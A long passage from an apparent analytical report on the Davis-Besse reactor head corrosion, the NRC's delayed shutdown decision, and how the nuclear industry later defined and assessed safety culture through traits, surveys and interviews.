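In April 2000, the month of the photographs, the NRC introduced its Reactor Oversight Process, which it still uses to rate plants. Each plant is rated green (acceptable), white, yellow or red, based on inspection findings and on figures that the companies report themselves, such as unplanned changes in power, failures of important equipment and coolant leakage. Davis-Besse received only green ratings until the hole was found, and its leak of 0.2 gallons a minute, against a limit of 1, counted as good performance.

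The new scheme also limited inspection reports to matters that the NRC considered more than minor, so the reports stopped mentioning the coolers and the filters. The agency dropped its procedure for inspecting boric acid programmes, which inspectors had seldom used because other work came first. Even before the new scheme, between February 1997 and March 2000, the regional office's assessments had mentioned the leakage once and had never mentioned the other signs.

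A good rating also made it less likely that anyone would correct it, because the regional office gave good performers less attention in its meetings and was busy with plants that had worse records. The post of senior project engineer for Davis-Besse was empty from September 1999 to May 2000, which included the refuelling stop. Across the industry, the NRC's inspection hours fell by more than a third between 1995 and 2001, close to the 40 per cent cut that its officials proposed in 2026. In 1999 the agency had also closed its office for studying operating experience at other plants.

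Other operators had little reason to think worse of Davis-Besse than the NRC did. At plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors, joints above the head often leaked, so some acid on the head was common and easily explained. The industry and the NRC both believed that a hot head would keep the acid dry. In 1993 the NRC had suggested that plants install more sensitive leak detectors, but no American plant had done so. Schaefer reports that a dozen European and Canadian plants had used such a system for a decade.

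The scheme did not measure safety culture. In 1998 the NRC's commissioners had rejected several ways of assessing a company's management directly and decided that inspectors should infer the quality of management from the plant's performance. That works if bad management soon produces bad results, but at Davis-Besse the results that counted were good for years because the managers had learned to clean up after the leak.

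### The order that the NRC drafted and dropped

In the spring of 2001 the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around several nozzles. Such cracks are more dangerous than lengthwise ones, because a nozzle can break off and leave a hole in the head. On 8 August the NRC sent operators a bulletin asking the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. A bulletin obliges a company only to reply. In Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002), the NRC's Brian Sheron complained that a critic, David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, had misunderstood this.

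Twelve reactors were in the groups of greatest concern, and the operators of ten offered to inspect them by the end of the year. The operator of D.C. Cook in Michigan agreed to stop in mid-January, but FirstEnergy wanted to keep Davis-Besse running until its refuelling stop, then due to start on 31 March 2002. It argued that the head met the rules and that waiting would reduce its workers' exposure to radiation. Money mattered too, as stopping on 31 December and staying shut until mid-February would have cost about $26 million in replacement power, at the rate during the 2000 stop. A short inspection would have cost less, but the company would still have had to shut down again to refuel.

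By then both the NRC and FirstEnergy had good reason to expect a leak. The six other reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox all had cracked nozzles and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. The rules allow no leakage through the wall of the reactor vessel. In September the NRC's staff tested the plant against five safety principles. They took these from guidance on changing a licence, because the agency had no guidance on shutting down a plant. They concluded that Davis-Besse failed four, and later that it probably failed the fifth. They drafted an order to shut it down.

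The NRC held back from ordering a shutdown because it thought it needed direct proof of a leak. GAO called this a "Catch-22", since the only way to get the proof was to shut down the reactor and look. Such orders were also rare. The agency had forced only one operating plant to shut down, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, in 1987, after finding control-room staff asleep. At the end of November 2001, with the draft order already before the commissioners, the NRC asked FirstEnergy what it could offer instead.

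The company replied the next day, offering to bring the refuelling stop forward to 16 February, lower the reactor's temperature from 605°F to 598°F, and assign an operator to start the emergency cooling if a nozzle broke off. One NRC official thought the measures were "window dressing", because a drop of seven degrees for seven weeks would hardly slow a crack. The NRC staff gave weight to the assigned operator, but learned later that the company had planned to give the task to someone who already had other duties. Some of the staff were uneasy, but none told their managers that the cracks were probably bad enough to break off a nozzle. The NRC accepted the offer within days.

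The NRC's letter referred to "considerable deliberation and increased management attention". The agency's critics quoted the phrase in *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, subtitled "NRC Has a Brain, But No Spine". The NRC kept no minutes of the decisive meeting and took a year to send the company its reasons for the decision.

The seven-week delay added little to the damage. The NRC's inspectors concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years, so a shutdown in December would have come too late to save the head. But it would have spared the public seven weeks of relying on a strip of lining to hold back the reactor's water.

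### A risk estimate for the wrong accident

Some NRC officials said that they had accepted the delay largely because of a calculation. The staff estimated the chance that a cracked nozzle would break off and cause a loss-of-coolant accident at 1 in 50 per year. FirstEnergy supplied the chance that such an accident would damage the core, about 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives the extra risk of core damage:

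0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 per year, or about 1 in 18,500.

Without the cracks, the plant's risk of core damage from all causes was between 40 and 66 in a million per year, so the cracks roughly doubled it. Under NRC guidance, a licence change generally can't add 10 in a million or more per year, and the estimated increase from the cracks was over five times that. The NRC put the added risk for the seven weeks alone at 5 in a million, though seven fifty-seconds of the annual estimate is about 7 in a million. Under its guidance on temporary exceptions, anything above 0.5 in a million is unacceptable.

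The NRC answered that the situation was temporary, that it had allowed much higher risks at other plants, and that it had not used the figure of 5 in a million. GAO found nothing in the agency's files to support that last claim. It also learned that officials had disagreed about the calculation at the time. One wanted the shutdown order because the data on cracking were too poor for any such estimate, and another ignored the figure and still recommended accepting the company's offer.

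A bigger fault was that the estimate covered only the chance that cracks running around a nozzle would make it break off. It left out lengthwise cracks and corrosion, which together made the hole. GAO relied on three academic consultants, including Thomas Pigford, who had thought the Three Mile Island commission was too hard on the industry. They judged that the French experience and published tests should have led the NRC to foresee corrosion. They also thought that if the staff had calculated the estimate's uncertainty, they would have found it so large that the estimate was of little use.

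Even so, GAO criticized the process and did not call the decision itself wrong, given what the NRC knew and that no accident followed. In a letter that May, NRC (2004) protested that GAO's draft was unbalanced and that the agency has to rely on companies to tell it the truth, as its regulations require. That is a fair point about the autumn of 2001, but a weaker one about the earlier years, when inspectors had seen most of the signs themselves.

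In a harsher report of December 2002, the NRC's own Inspector General found that the delay was largely meant to spare FirstEnergy the financial effects of an early shutdown, according to the trade magazine ENR. The chairman, Meserve (2003), replied for a unanimous commission in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* that one of the five findings was partly correct and the rest were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". GAO looked for records that would settle the dispute but found none, because the NRC had not written down its reasons.

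### The inquiries and the bill

The NRC's Lessons-Learned Task Force concluded in September 2002 that the company could have prevented the damage. It gave three reasons why nobody had. The NRC, the plant and the industry had not followed up on experience at other plants, Davis-Besse had not given safety issues proper attention, and the NRC had not put together what it knew. At the plant, the task force found overstretched engineers, repairs that treated symptoms to minimise disruption to production, and managers who asked too few questions. It also found weaknesses in the programme for handling employees' concerns. In one case the company had sent a man to work on an air cooler without a respirator, although he had said he was afraid of breathing in the acid.

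The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. One of the two they rejected called for the agency to review how companies weigh money when they decide on repairs. By March 2004 the NRC had carried out fewer than half of the endorsed recommendations.

The task force had not examined the decision to delay the shutdown or proposed any way of assessing safety culture. GAO recommended that the NRC write guidance on when to close a plant and find a way of assessing safety culture that would give early warning. GAO had made a similar recommendation about assessing managers in 1997, after which the NRC withdrew the money for the work. In 2004 the NRC rejected both ideas. It said that judgements about culture were subjective, and that looking into a company's organisation came too close to managing it.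 The NRC later changed its mind about culture and revised its inspections.

In a leaked report, INPO gave the root cause as a habit of putting production ahead of safety and, according to Schaefer, warned that this could be a broader problem in the industry. INPO's spokesman would not discuss the details but said that human failings accounted for a growing share of the problems at American plants.

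The plant was out of service from February 2002 until the NRC approved its restart in March 2004. The shutdown cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, including $348 million for replacement power, whereas a routine refuelling stop cost about $60 million. The NRC fined the company more than $5 million, its largest fine, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay a further $28 million in penalties, restitution and community projects in return for deferred criminal prosecution. The fine and the settlement together came to about a twentieth of the cost of the shutdown. The company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC while arguing for the delay. In 2007 a jury convicted David Geisen, who had managed design engineering at the plant, and Andrew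 Siemaszko of concealing facts and making false statements, and acquitted a third man. Both convicted men received probation and small fines.

Safety culture was one of the last matters the NRC settled before the restart. The company had commissioned an independent evaluation in 2003, and in a survey that November about 17 per cent of staff and contractors still thought that managers cared more about cost and schedule than about safety and quality. The NRC let the reactor restart on condition that outsiders assess the plant every year for five years, and it said it was satisfied in 2009.

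### Was it culture?

The NRC's 2014 digest identifies weak safety culture as the root cause of the damage. The 2002 task force did not use the term, and the damage can be fully explained without it. The alloy was prone to cracking, and it cracked in every reactor of that make. Experts on both sides believed that the head would stay dry. The inspection rules did not require anyone to remove the insulation, and the legal limit on leakage was 40 times the leak that made the hole. Each of these faults has a technical remedy, and from 2003 the NRC ordered plants to examine their reactor heads thoroughly. In 2010 one of these compulsory inspections found cracked nozzles at Davis-Besse again, a year after the NRC had declared the plant's organisational problems fixed. The inspection would probably have found the cracks even at a plant with a poor safety culture, provided the company carried it out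 and reported the results honestly.

INPO's warning also weakens culture as an explanation. If many plants were putting production first, that cannot explain why only one had a hole in its reactor. The investigators also had the same difficulty as INSAG at Chernobyl, because they looked for faults after the event and had not looked for them at a sound plant for comparison.

But a partial comparison with the other Babcock & Wilcox plants supports the cultural explanation. They had the same alloy, the same mistaken belief about dry acid, the same rules and, by the end of 2001, cracked and leaking nozzles. None of them had a comparable cavity, and NEI reported that no other plant appeared to be heading for one. Luck may explain some of this, since the crack at Davis-Besse was long and there were only six other plants. But the clearest recorded difference is how long Davis-Besse left acid on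 its reactor head.

Anyone could have asked why coolers that had seldom needed cleaning now needed it about once a month, without knowing how boric acid corrodes steel. Ignorance of metallurgy also does not explain why work orders recorded a dirty reactor head as clean. The false statements to the NRC were more serious than a cultural weakness.

The plant's habits are the best explanation of why the hole kept growing for four years, though engineering explains how it could form and the NRC's scheme explains why the ratings missed it. The word "culture" is loose if it only sums up those habits after the event. The concept would have been useful in 2000 if it had helped inspectors decide which habits to look for. Several had left records that an inspector could have counted, such as the repeated cleanings, the modification the company had postponed for more than ten years, and the job it had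 marked as finished but hadn't finished. The NRC had not given its inspectors a list of such records to count, and INPO published its principles for a strong safety culture only in 2004.

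## Turning the definition into traits an observer can look for

In November 2004, more than two and a half years after workers found the hole at Davis-Besse, INPO published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*. An industry advisory group had drawn up its eight principles in response to the damage. Under these principles, everyone is personally responsible for nuclear safety, leaders show their commitment to it, people trust one another, and decisions put safety first. Staff treat nuclear technology as special and question what they see, and the organisation keeps learning and examining its own safety.

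Under each principle, INPO listed attributes, which are more specific behaviours that an assessor can look for. Some describe what Davis-Besse had failed to do. Staff should analyse anomalies "in the aggregate", whereas FirstEnergy had recognised each of its problems but missed what they meant together. Staff should also distinguish prudent choices from those that are merely allowable, such as Davis-Besse's continued operation with leakage that stayed within the legal limit.

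In 2006 the NRC revised its Reactor Oversight Process so that inspectors would pay more attention to culture, using its own list of 13 components, such as resources, work control and decision-making. The NRC's and INPO's lists covered much the same ground, but their categories did not match. For example, a table on the NRC's website pairs INPO's questioning attitude with the NRC's corrective action programme, a system for tracking repairs. Tom Houghton of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's policy body, said in Nuclear Engineering International's *US industry codifies nuclear safety culture* that, as a result, the regulator would report a weakness in one area and the plant would reply that it was in another.

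### A new definition

The NRC also regulates hospitals that use radioactive material, and neither list suited them. In 2008 the commissioners told their staff to write a safety culture policy that would apply to every licensee and cover security as well as safety. The staff started by adapting INSAG's 1991 definition, but in February 2010 a workshop panel agreed on a new one. The panel included people from power plants, fuel factories, medicine, industry and INPO, as well as members of the public. The commissioners adopted the new definition in the NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011), and INPO uses the same wording. Under this definition, safety culture is "the core values and behaviors" that result when leaders and staff commit together to emphasising safety over competing goals, to protect people and the environment.

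INSAG had called safety culture an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes" that gives safety issues, "as an overriding priority", the attention their significance warrants. Replacing attitudes with behaviours gives observers something they can see, such as somebody stopping a job. But the new definition doesn't mention an organisation's structure, which INSAG's "characteristics" covered. It also drops the idea that attention should be in proportion to an issue's significance, so it is less help with people who are sincerely committed to safety but wrong about what is dangerous, as some of the RBMK's designers apparently were.

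"Emphasize" is weaker than "overriding priority". INPO explains that the definition has to serve every industry that uses nuclear technology, and adds that nuclear safety remains the overriding priority at a power plant. The softer wording makes sense for a hospital, which sometimes has to accept a radiation risk to treat a patient. Even the Union of Concerned Scientists, a persistent critic of the NRC, grants in *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) that safety should not be the only factor in a decision.

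The NRC's staff had also included security in their draft. Commenters warned that the word would confuse many licensees, so the commissioners left it out of the definition and the traits and discussed it in the surrounding text instead.

### From 150 suggestions to ten traits

Participants in the February 2010 workshop also had to describe what the definition looks like in practice. They made about 150 suggestions, which NRC (2010) lists in full. Some concern systems, such as analysing the root causes of defects. Others are personal commitments, such as "I will get enough sleep before working" or a promise from someone who handles radioactive material not to be a "wild cowboy".

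The participants used their judgement to sort these into eight draft traits. They put "questioning attitude" under a trait about reporting problems. Under leadership, they put the suggestion about telling allowable choices from prudent ones and another about who has the authority to decide. As a result, two of INPO's eight principles no longer had traits of their own.

The NRC's staff soon brought back the questioning attitude because they thought the list needed to address complacency. INPO had surveyed people at operating plants, partly to test the workshop's traits. Their answers supported those traits and also strongly supported a questioning attitude. Opinions varied when the NRC asked the public about adding complacency, but the 2011 policy included it in the ninth trait.

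Decision-making became a separate trait again only for power reactors. In December 2011 the NRC held the first of four public workshops on what it called a common language. The workshop panel grouped terms and examples under the nine traits and decided that decision-making was equally important and needed its own heading. In April 2012 it divided the ten traits into 40 attributes. At the last two workshops, in November 2012 and January 2013, it agreed on examples for each attribute and defined the levels of staff.

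INPO published the ten traits and their attributes in December 2012 in *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (INPO 12-012). The NRC's *Safety Culture Common Language* (NUREG-2165) followed in March 2014 and includes more than 200 examples. The names of the nine traits below come from the NRC's brochure about its policy, *Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2012).

| INPO's ten traits | NRC's nine traits | Plain meaning |
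|---|---|---|
| Personal accountability | Personal accountability | Everyone takes responsibility for safety. |
| Questioning attitude | Questioning attitude | People look for what might be wrong instead of assuming that all is well. |
| Safety communication | Effective safety communication | People pass on what others need to know, including bad news for the boss. |
| Leadership accountability | Leadership safety values and actions | Managers' decisions match what they say about safety. |
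| Decision-making | No separate trait | People decide carefully and act only once they have shown that the action is safe. |
| Respectful work environment | Respectful work environment | People trust one another and listen to those who disagree. |
| Continuous learning | Continuous learning | The organisation learns from its own mistakes and from other plants. |
| Problem identification and resolution | Problem identification and resolution | Staff report faults early, find the causes and fix them, giving serious ones the most attention. |
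| Environment for raising concerns | Environment for raising concerns | Anyone can raise a safety concern without fear of punishment. |
| Work processes | Work processes | Staff plan and control each job so that the plant stays safe. |

The NRC does not explain at length why reactors needed decision-making as a tenth trait. One likely reason is that someone at a power plant regularly has to decide whether a reactor with a suspected fault can keep running. INPO had made decision-making a principle in 2004, and it was already among the NRC's 13 components. Treating it as part of leadership would also have hidden the role of operators, who have the authority to put the plant in a safe condition when they are unsure what is happening.

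The trait also contains the most demanding attribute on the list, conservative bias. It reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring staff to show that an action is safe before going ahead. In the autumn of 2001, the NRC instead thought it needed proof of a leak at Davis-Besse before it could order FirstEnergy to shut down. Under conservative bias, the company would have had to show that the head was sound before running the reactor into February.

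WANO, the operators' international body, issued its own edition, *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2013), to replace its 2006 principles. It keeps INPO's ten traits and 40 attributes with small changes, some of which loosen the wording. INPO's attribute on reporting requires individuals to identify problems completely, accurately and promptly, while WANO's requires only that they do so promptly. Both call for a confidential way to raise concerns, free from the influence of line managers. INPO describes a process that resolves those concerns in a timely, effective way, while WANO says only that this is expected.

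### What operators, the regulator and the public wanted

The industry had asked for a shared vocabulary before the NRC began writing its policy, and the NRC postponed the request until the policy was done. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *You Say Tomato, I Say Tow-MAH-toe* (2012) compared working with two sets of terms to converting Fahrenheit to Celsius in your head during a conversation.

Operators also wanted the industry to lead the assessment of safety culture, with the NRC overseeing it. They thought the regulator judged a plant's culture on too little evidence, sometimes on four violations in a year that its inspectors had attributed to the same cause. A plant could also use its own repair records, audits and employee complaints. Nuclear Engineering International reports that staff at the Hope Creek plant in New Jersey assigned each such record to one attribute of INPO's 2004 principles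 and looked for the principle with the most problems. The results were not very surprising, but they suggested that people were neglecting to check their own and one another's work. A spokesman for another operator, Dominion, said the aim was to find problems before the regulator did.

The NRC wanted plainer wording that its inspectors and the plants would understand in the same way. *Singing From the Same Safety Culture Song Sheet* (Frahm, 2014) gives an example from the new guidance for inspectors. The old text required that the licensee "defines and effectively communicates expectations regarding procedural compliance" and that personnel follow procedures. The new text requires only that individuals follow them. Frahm, an NRC engineer, thought the new wording simpler and less bureaucratic, and it is. But it omits the company's duty, so only the worker can fail to meet the requirement.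 Other attributes do put duties on managers, such as coaching staff in the working areas of the plant. Still, the omission is odd, because INSAG's first report on Chernobyl had overemphasized operators' breaches of procedure.

Members of the public could take part in the workshops, but the NRC describes the result as language agreed on by its staff and the nuclear industry. INPO's document names 42 advisers. Eight worked for the NRC, and one, the lawyer Billie Garde, had long represented the interests of employees who raise concerns. A reader of Frahm's post asked the NRC to use English that people outside the industry could understand. Another hoped the agency was not learning "nuclear-ese" so well that it forgot whom it worked for. A third replied that the agency had no duty to bring nuclear engineering down to the level of schoolchildren.

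The two critics had a point, because shared terms help a regulator and a company talk to each other but don't help anyone else follow them. Commenters on the policy had asked how the NRC would enforce it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC and Safety Culture* mocked the agency for praising safety culture in a policy statement, which isn't binding, without requiring it. The group worried most about retaliation. It thinks workers are the most likely to notice a fault, and that safety suffers when managers ignore or punish them.

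### A questioning attitude, in detail

The trait of a questioning attitude goes back to INSAG, and the NRC added it to its list to address complacency. People with this attitude "continuously challenge existing conditions and activities" to find discrepancies that might lead to a mistake. The common language divides the trait into four attributes.

| Attribute | What people do | One of the agreed examples |
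|---|---|---|
| Nuclear is recognised as special and unique | They understand that complex technology can fail in unpredictable ways. | Executives ask probing questions about anomalies at the plant. |
| Challenge the unknown | They stop when conditions are uncertain, and deal with the risk before going on. | If staff cannot carry out a written step, they stop until someone resolves it. |
| Challenge assumptions | They speak up when they think something is wrong. | Managers question justifications that seem to give safety too little weight. |
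| Avoid complacency | They plan for mistakes and hidden faults while expecting success. | Workers review the site and the planned job every time, instead of relying on past successes. |

Suppose an assessor watches a crew prepare to test a pump. One step in the procedure is to close a valve that isn't there. The crew stop, call the control room and wait for a corrected procedure, although the test is already late. This counts in their favour, especially because the delay gave them a reason to carry on. The work order should show when they stopped and who corrected the step.

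The handling of the air coolers at Davis-Besse is evidence that the plant lacked this trait. The staff who cleaned the coolers saw that they had begun to need cleaning often, but the company made the work routine instead of treating the change as an anomaly. An assessor could have found this lapse by counting work orders, without interviewing anyone.

Other cases are harder to judge. Suppose the pump test gives an odd pressure reading. The crew stops and calls a technician, who has seen this gauge drift before. He replaces it, the new one reads normally, and the test goes ahead. One assessor might credit the crew with stopping, consulting an expert and resolving the problem before continuing, while another might mark them down for blaming the gauge and checking nothing else.

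The panel's draft examples in the NRC's *Nuclear Safety Culture Common Language* (2013) described good practice as investigating abnormal readings thoroughly rather than attributing them to the instruments. The final version warns only against attributing them to the instruments "automatically". The change is sensible, since gauges do fail, but assessors must now decide what counts as automatic. They could ask whether a second instrument agreed with the new gauge, and how often staff had already replaced the old one. A fifth replacement in a year would look a lot like what happened at Davis-Besse, where staff kept changing the filters on the radiation monitors after failing to find out what was clogging them.

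Because the traits overlap, assessors who agree on the facts can still file them differently. The panel tried to reduce the overlap in its drafts. In the January 2013 draft, the expectation that managers will shut down a reactor when its condition is uncertain appeared under both questioning attitude and decision-making. The final version lists it only under decision-making. A reviewer's note on the January draft suggested moving teamwork from personal accountability to communication or work processes, but it stayed under personal accountability.

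The choice of which trait to file a lapse under matters when somebody adds up the entries, as the staff at Hope Creek did. The decision to leave acid on the reactor head at Davis-Besse in 2000 could count as a failure to challenge assumptions, because people believed the acid would stay dry. It could also count as poor decision-making, because the restart date took priority, or as poor documentation, because the work order recorded the cleaning as done. If different assessors spread ten such lapses over three traits, none of the totals may look alarming.

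### What a list forces its writers to choose

The number of traits seems to be a matter of convenience. The NRC's *Developing Common Safety Culture Principles/Characteristics/Traits*, a handout for the 2010 workshop, listed eight traits from the NRC, eight from INPO and five from the IAEA, and asked participants what they would add or remove. The NRC acknowledges in its policy that its nine traits may not be the only ones that matter. INPO's survey is some evidence that the divisions match how plant staff think, but it also supported a trait that the workshop had merged into another.

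A longer list is more specific, but it is harder to remember and overlaps more. The 40 attributes are also divided unevenly among the traits, with eight for leadership and two for raising concerns. An assessor who counted attributes would give managers' conduct four times the weight of employees' freedom to speak, which the Union of Concerned Scientists would surely dispute. The panel probably didn't intend this weighting, and neither INPO nor the NRC assigns weights.

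INPO also had to decide whether to list beliefs or behaviours. It describes culture as a group's shared assumptions, the equivalent of an individual's personality, and defines a trait as a "pattern of thinking, feeling, and behaving". But a list of assumptions would be little use to an observer in a plant, and most of the attributes describe things people do or systems the organisation runs. Only a few begin with what individuals "understand". Fourteen of the 40 come under management systems, which restores much of the structure that the definition left out.

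Listing behaviours makes them easier to stage for observers. One of the agreed examples is that leaders publicly praise behaviour that reflects a good safety culture, which any manager can arrange on the day of a visit. Another is that leaders support people who stop work for safety reasons. This is harder to stage because it requires a real stoppage, a record of what it cost and a worker who can say what happened afterwards.

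The panel kept one set of traits and attributes for the whole organisation but wrote many of the examples for particular levels: executives, senior managers, managers, supervisors and individual contributors, plus contractors. An INPO supplement similarly describes the behaviours expected at each level. This seems right, because a maintenance worker shows a questioning attitude by checking the site before each job, while an executive shows it by asking why a reading is odd and pressing managers until they know. Without levels, assessors would be tempted to look mainly at the people who handle the equipment, who are the easiest to watch. But at Davis-Besse, the NRC's task force found that managers had asked too few questions.

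The size of licensees was a harder problem, because the NRC also licenses businesses that consist of one person. The handout included the question of how to tailor a list to them. It is unclear, for example, how trust could permeate a one-person business. At the NRC's *Briefing on Status of Outreach and Educational Efforts with External Stakeholders* (2012), the chairman, Gregory Jaczko, said that no single approach would suit everyone from clinics to reactor operators. The solution was to keep the nine traits very general for all licensees and to write the 40 attributes for power reactors alone.

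The list of nine traits began as an aid to reflection, and the brochure on it says the NRC did not develop the traits for inspection. INPO had also been cautious, describing a plant's safety culture as a point on a continuum and advising managers to follow trends over time instead of absolute values. From January 2014, however, within about a year of the last workshop, the NRC built the related common language into its reactor inspections, where inspectors use it to label the causes of their findings.

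### Is this only good management?

Most of the list would suit an airline or a bank if the word "nuclear" were removed. Treating people with respect, learning from mistakes, defining who is responsible and giving staff the tools they need are standard business advice. One commenter told the NRC that a policy which applied to everybody could only be a "strategic utterance", and the staff decided that the objection did not apply. The NRC's own training material supports the commenter to some extent, since one of the case studies in its *Safety Culture Educational Resource* is a collision between two Metrorail trains in Washington.

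INPO answers that a nuclear plant needs a safety culture as well as a healthy organisational culture, because of the radioactive material, the energy concentrated in the core and the decay heat that continues after shutdown. That is a good reason to demand more of a nuclear plant, but the list barely reflects it. In 2004 the special nature of nuclear technology was one of the eight principles, with attributes about core cooling and the barriers around the fuel. By 2012 it had become an attribute of the questioning attitude, described only in terms of complex technologies failing in unpredictable ways, which is also true of aircraft. Some of the earlier material remains in the examples, but the only attribute that mentions a physical feature of a reactor is the one on design margins.

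A better defence is that the traits are meant for moments when goals conflict. The NRC describes them as patterns that emphasise safety particularly in such situations. Conservative bias is the clearest case, because in an ordinary business the person who wants to stop production usually has to justify it. INPO weakens this defence a little by describing safety, production and cost control as "quite complementary". Over the long run they may be, but an assessor learns little about priorities from a year in which they never clashed. The useful evidence comes from decisions such as delaying a restart, postponing a repair or stopping a test.

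INPO bases its claim that shortfalls in these traits contribute significantly to accidents and near misses on what "experience has shown". The events it names are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Davis-Besse and Fukushima, so, like the investigators at Chernobyl and Davis-Besse, it has no sound plants for comparison. Testing whether the traits identify safer plants means scoring many plants on them and comparing the scores with how the plants perform.

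## Judging a plant: evaluations, surveys and interviews

Assessors usually judge a plant's safety culture by combining a staff survey, interviews, observation of people at work and a review of documents, because each method misses things that another may catch.

Davis-Besse is a useful example because the consultants who assessed it explained their methods as well as their conclusions. FirstEnergy had promised an independent evaluation as part of its plan to restart the reactor, and the team visited in February 2003. Its report, dated 14 April, is Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003). Staff had rated the plant highly for its attention to safety, but the consultants concluded that the characteristics of a good safety culture were "not yet clearly evident" there.

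### Whom to assess, and who should do it

Assessors first have to decide whose culture to judge. The assessment should extend beyond the plant, since the people who approve budgets and restart dates often work elsewhere. The consultants covered every department at Davis-Besse, as well as FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary and part of the parent company. They spent a day interviewing at the corporate offices in Akron and noticed that FirstEnergy's public website did not mention safety in its statements of vision, mission or strategy.

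The survey was also too narrow. It went only to the plant's 830 permanent, full-time staff, although contractors often did the more hazardous jobs, according to people the team interviewed. The plant's accident statistics left out contractors too, which partly explains its good industrial safety record.

INPO had not yet published its principles, so the consultants judged the plant against five characteristics from a 2002 INSAG report. In a plant with a good safety culture, everyone recognises safety as a value, accountability for it is clear, it is part of every activity, leaders actively promote it, and the organisation learns. Under each characteristic, the consultants listed objectives and the behaviours they would measure. To test accountability, for example, they asked whether people knew their responsibilities and had the authority to carry them out.

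The consultants borrowed their idea of culture from Edgar Schein, a writer on organisations, who divided it into three layers. The top two are artifacts, which anyone can see, such as a safety poster, and claimed values, such as "safety first". The deepest layer is basic assumptions, which people rarely state because they take them for granted. Assessors want to know these assumptions but can only infer them, mostly from cases where people's conduct doesn't match the slogans.

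Four consultants worked on site, and two colleagues oversaw the work and reviewed the report. They came from outside FirstEnergy, but that did not by itself make them independent, because the company had commissioned them and needed a good result to restart its reactor. Their method, however, existed before the job. Researchers had developed it with the NRC's support by 1991, the Canadian regulator had adapted it, and two Spanish plants had used it. That limited how far anyone could shape the evaluation to suit FirstEnergy, and the team could compare the survey results with those from other plants.

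### The survey, and what an average hides

The consultants gave out a paper survey from 4 to 6 February, and 661 people, or 79.6 per cent, completed it. A survey reaches far more people than interviews can and allows comparisons between departments, but it shows very little about why people answer as they do.

It is easy to miss problems by reading only a survey's overall score. At Davis-Besse, the overall score for attention to safety was high, but managers rated it higher than everyone else did. Performance, Safety, and Health Associates had not typically found that difference at other plants that took the same survey. The results by group, together with the interviews, showed where the problems were.

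| Group at Davis-Besse | What the consultants found |
|---|---|
| Top executives and directors | They doubted that the plant's staff were capable of getting the job done. |
| Operations | Staff understood the dangers of their work and had clear jobs. They were among the most positive about communication from managers. |
| Maintenance | Staff scored lowest on owning a problem until somebody resolved it. They were sceptical that the plant was free of blame. |
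| Radiation protection and chemistry | Staff understood the dangers of their work, but trusted communications less than most and thought the company rewarded people for avoiding responsibility. |
| Security | Staff shared the doubts about blame and knew less than most about what would happen if a system failed. |
| Plant engineering | Staff had one of the lowest opinions of how well the plant coordinated its work. |
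| Union-represented staff | They were less likely than others to agree that the plant rarely punished people for reporting mistakes. |

A simple calculation shows how easily a good average can hide a frightened department. Britain's regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), offers companies a survey called the Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory, which scores answers from 1 to 5. Suppose a plant has 600 workers. On whether they feel safe reporting a problem, 560 average 4.1, and the 40 people in one department average 2.2. The plant's score is

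(560 × 4.1 + 40 × 2.2) / 600 = 3.97.

ONR's *A Practical Guide for Enhancing Safety Culture* (2025) puts the industry average for this topic at 4.00 and suggests investigating scores of 3.77 or below, so the plant looks ordinary. If half of the frightened department is too afraid to answer, the score rises to 4.03 and the plant looks better than average. So when people do not answer, as 169 did not at Davis-Besse, assessors should find out which departments they work in.

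Breaking the results down by department helps, but averages for small teams can mislead. ONR advises companies not to apply its benchmarks to them, because a single dissatisfied person can drag down the average. A low score from a dozen people is a reason to talk to them, but it is not conclusive by itself. ONR also suggests looking at the proportions of negative, neutral and positive answers, which would reveal the 40 unhappy workers more readily than an average.

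The choice of benchmark also affects which scores are flagged. ONR's threshold for investigation is one standard deviation below the industry average. About 15 per cent of organisations should fall below that point, which is about two of the only 15 in the benchmark. Scores for spotting early warning signs are high and tightly bunched, so the threshold there is 4.43. Scores for confidence that somebody will act on a report are lower and more spread out, and the threshold is 3.32. A company could score 4.4 on the first and 3.4 on the second, and only the first would be flagged. For reasons like this, ONR tells managers to weigh the scores against their own site's risks.

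Benchmarks also can't reveal a weakness that the whole industry shares. Operators of the other Babcock & Wilcox reactors thought a little boric acid on the reactor head was harmless too, so a survey on this question in 2000 might have made Davis-Besse look typical.

### Interviews and coached answers

The consultants asked for 96 interviews at Davis-Besse and held 88, each lasting about an hour. Six of the eight they couldn't schedule were with people in operations, the department that runs the reactor. An assessor should treat missing interviews like missing survey answers, though in this case operations had some of the better survey results.

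At the interview, each person also rated the organisation on behavioural scales, which turn impressions into numbers. The team had chosen 11 behaviours, such as communication and learning from experience, and gave each person the scales for four. That produced about 330 ratings, or about 30 for each behaviour, which is enough for a general picture but too few for firm comparisons among a dozen departments.

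Interviewees can rehearse opinions much more easily than examples. Several people told the consultants that managers still sent mixed messages about safety and production. This is convincing because some people gave details, such as being told to tighten and test valves when they would have preferred to repack them. ONR also recommends asking open questions and requesting specific examples.

The staff at Davis-Besse had good reason to give the answers that the company wanted. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC* recounts that in late 2003 concerns about safety culture were still delaying the restart, although the company had finished its repairs. Months earlier, employees were asking the consultants how long head office would keep paying for an idle reactor. The company had also suspended most training but kept its courses on raising safety concerns. So when most people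 told the consultants that raising concerns had never been a problem, they might have been telling the truth, repeating what the courses had taught them or protecting their jobs.

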